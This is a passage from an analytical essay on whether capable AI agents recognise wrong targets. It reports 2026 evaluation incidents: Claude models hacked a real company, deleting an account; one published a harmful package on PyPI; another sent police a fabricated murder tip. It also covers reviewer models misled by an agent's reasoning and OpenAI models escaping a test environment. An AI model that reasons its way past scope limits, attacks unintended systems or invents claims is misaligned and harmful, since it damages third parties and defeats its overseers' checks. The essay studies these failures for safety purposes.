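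An agent has to do more than notice, though. Let $v$ be the chance that a clue to the mistake reaches the agent, $n$ the chance that it notices the clue, and $r$ the chance that it then stops or asks. The share of wrong targets on which it acts anyway is

$$1 - v\,n\,r$$

If $v$ and $r$ are both 0.5, raising $n$ from 0.6 to 1 lowers the share only from 85% to 75%. More capable models surely notice more, but they can do little to raise $v$ when a search tool hides the second customer, and several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on whether they have a higher $r$.

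### A real company with an invented company's name

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack by giving them invented companies to break into. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes an exercise in which the invented company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of the invented company's chat application. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. The prompt also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

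In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the right target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real business. It wrote that the website was real and carried on, copying users' email addresses, reading their chat histories and deleting an account. It stopped only when the system no longer responded.

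Four runs went wrong in this way. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The model saw the clues and described them correctly, but went ahead. This was a wrong-target action because Anthropic wanted the model to break into a company's application, but not that company's.

Anthropic looked into the reasons in a second report, on September 9. The researchers paused the recorded run at various points and asked the model what it was dealing with. In 89% of its answers the model said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had authorisation. On average, it gave a 25% chance that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

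That is a very high chance of having the wrong target. If the utility's agent were equally unsure about Julia, asking the $5 question would prevent about $4,500 of expected harm. But Opus 4.7 gave its estimate only because someone asked for it. When the researchers replayed key moments without asking, the model considered ownership or permission in its reasoning in 1.5% of replays.

The wording of the question also mattered. After the model said that it was authorised, the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. The second question strongly hints at the right answer, so it isn't clear how much the model had understood by itself. Still, asking an agent "Which instruction names this customer?" is probably better than asking "Are you sure?"

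The researchers also edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. The table shows what the model did about the real company.

| What the researchers added | Left it alone (%) | Only read pages or data (%) | Went further (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3 | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 33.3 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 77.1 | 20.8 | 2.1 |
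| A message to the model that access was prohibited | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The model responded to evidence about whether its task covered the company. More proof that the company was real had no effect, because the model had already identified it as real. Likewise, an agent at the utility would need evidence that the clerk's order is not about Julia Alvarez, since more proof that she is a genuine customer would not help.

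### Two more models, and one that stopped

Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real site for a simulated one and published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and never seriously reconsidered.

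The same model could read the evidence correctly in other circumstances. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said it was dealing with a real system for about 1% of its actions.

When the researchers added stronger signs that the site was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It stopped publishing by the original route only when a line stated outright that this was a live host on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

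An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its assigned target when the target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. While searching for it, the model found unrelated machines nearby, mistook them for other competitors' targets and broke into one. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

The model backed off partly by luck, although its behaviour looks like what optimists expect. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. If the chances are not independent, the model might never stop in some runs. The real company's name did matter, since the figure fell to zero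 when the researchers replaced it with a fictitious one.

The model behaved much better when the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise had broken. It then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone, every time. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise that it had made impossible, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times over the run, and between attempts it got into somebody else's machine.

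### Anthropic's two readings

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness, the software that runs the test, had given the models false information. Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped. It said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish it.

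By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the first point. It still blamed the set-up error for letting the models out, but it now also found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the model to continue, and recklessness, which is a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written.

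The revised reading is better supported because Anthropic tested the models' own explanations by changing the evidence, whereas its first reading relied mainly on those explanations. Both readings are Anthropic's judgments of its own products. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, but had not yet done so when the revised reading appeared.

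To see whether newer models would do better, Anthropic also had them take over the recorded runs just before the harmful step. The table shows how often each model did not take that step on its next turn.

| Where the replay began | Model from the incident (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 about to commit to publishing | 23 | 100 | 85 |
| Research model about to approach nearby machines | near 0 | near 0 | 75 |
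| Opus 4.7 on finding the company with the same name | 17 | 48 | 82 |

The improvement is large in the last row, which is the closest to the Alvarez problem. But in the second row, Opus 5 did no better than the research model, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back in about 85% of replays. Each replay also covers only a single turn in a history that another model had written, so the results can't show what the newer models would have done from the start.

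Full simulations gave a less encouraging result. In exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models were much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake. In another set of simulations, Opus 4.6 tried to get past the boundary of a test environment in 56% of runs, compared with none for Mythos 5.1.

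Anthropic found no single reason why Mythos 5 was so much worse than less capable models, but a training choice seems to be part of the explanation. Anthropic had trained two versions. The training for one included impossible exercises and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The training for the other left these out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake.

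A company can train a model to ask fewer questions because its customers find them annoying, and the model may still become more capable in every other way. This is a serious problem for the view that more capable agents will notice a wrong target. An agent that never asks the clerk questions will probably seem like an improvement until it cuts off service to the wrong customer.

### Incidents of a different kind

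Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's description of that incident mentions no confusion over names. OpenAI's models had to get past a barrier to reach the outside world, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that somebody had left open. The OpenAI case concerns whether models respect limits, so it provides little evidence about whether they can tell two targets apart.

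In October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the fullest account. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which had a police tip form. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

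The model wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), so the model had made up the sighting. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

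This was not a misidentification, because the model did not mistake the police for anyone else and no other recipient was intended. Its message mentioned the case and the street, so it had evidently taken in what the page was about, though that doesn't show whether it expected a detective to read the tip. Even if it thought the form was a harmless practice page, it would have been wrong about whether its action had consequences, not about whose form it was. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies the incident as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have.

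A second identifier would not have prevented the tip, but a rule against submitting forms on live sites would have. Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police it had stopped the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Nobody at either organisation noticed the tip for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

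### Weighing the incidents against the experiments

The incidents can't show how often agents attack the wrong target. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. But most runs didn't present a real company with the right name. Anthropic doesn't report the more useful figure, the share of runs in which a model found such a company and left it alone. The tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and the models were instructed to attack something.

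In the controlled experiments, the newest models investigated any sign of a second record and acted only when there was none. The models in the incidents were less careful, partly because they were older. The experiments included Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any of them. The signs may also have differed in kind. A count of two records shows that the agent's description is ambiguous, but the words "real website" reveal a wrong company only if the agent considers what its instructions cover. When Anthropic added a sign that made clear whether the instructions covered the target, Opus 4.7 mostly obeyed it.

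Both kinds of evidence suggest that noticing a wrong target depends more on clear signs of the error than on how capable the agent is. Opus 4.7 had scored within a tenth of a percentage point of the best result in Liu and colleagues' tests of when to hold back, which suggests that a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee the same restraint in a long and frustrating task.

The incidents show that a reminder about scope can lose much of its effect within a few turns, a weakness that the experiments were too short to detect. Anthropic inserted a reminder into Mythos 5's run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since then. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other two runs they studied closely.

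If this holds for ordinary office work, an agent that sees two Alvarezes at the start of a job may no longer take the ambiguity into account when it calls the disconnection tool. It would need to be reminded at that point, which the utility's server could do by replying to the call with a warning.

A capable model's written reasoning can also lead its reviewer into the same mistake. Anthropic uses a second model to look for dangerous behaviour in completed runs. This reviewer flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A model that reviews cut-offs should therefore see the clerk's request and the account the agent chose, but perhaps not the agent's explanation of why they match.

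### A test that would settle it

The existing evidence leaves $v$, $n$ and $r$ tangled together. A utility or a research group could separate them by giving several generations of models the same cut-off requests, half of them with a second customer who fits, and randomly varying three things:

- The sign that reaches the agent. It could get none, an indirect one such as a zero balance, a count of two, or a message that the order doesn't cover this account.
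- The number of steps between the sign and the cut-off, perhaps none, ten or a hundred.
- Whether the agent has a working way to ask the clerk or give up.

The researchers would record separately whether the agent investigated the sign that it had the wrong target and whether it went ahead. Optimists about more capable agents would be right if newer models made fewer mistakes, even with an indirect sign and a hundred steps, without holding back more often when only one customer fits. If newer models investigated more signs but went ahead just as often, the remedy would be to change how companies train them.

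The agent must not be able to tell that it is being tested, since the models in Anthropic's simulations behaved worst when they correctly concluded that the scenario wasn't real. The utility could use genuine requests and records, and have the disconnection tool hold each order until an employee had established which customer the clerk meant. The test would then look like ordinary work to the agent. It would need many requests, because mistakes may be rare. If one model cut off the wrong customer in 2% of cases where another customer had the same name, and its successor did so in 1%, the utility would need to test each model on about 2,300 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
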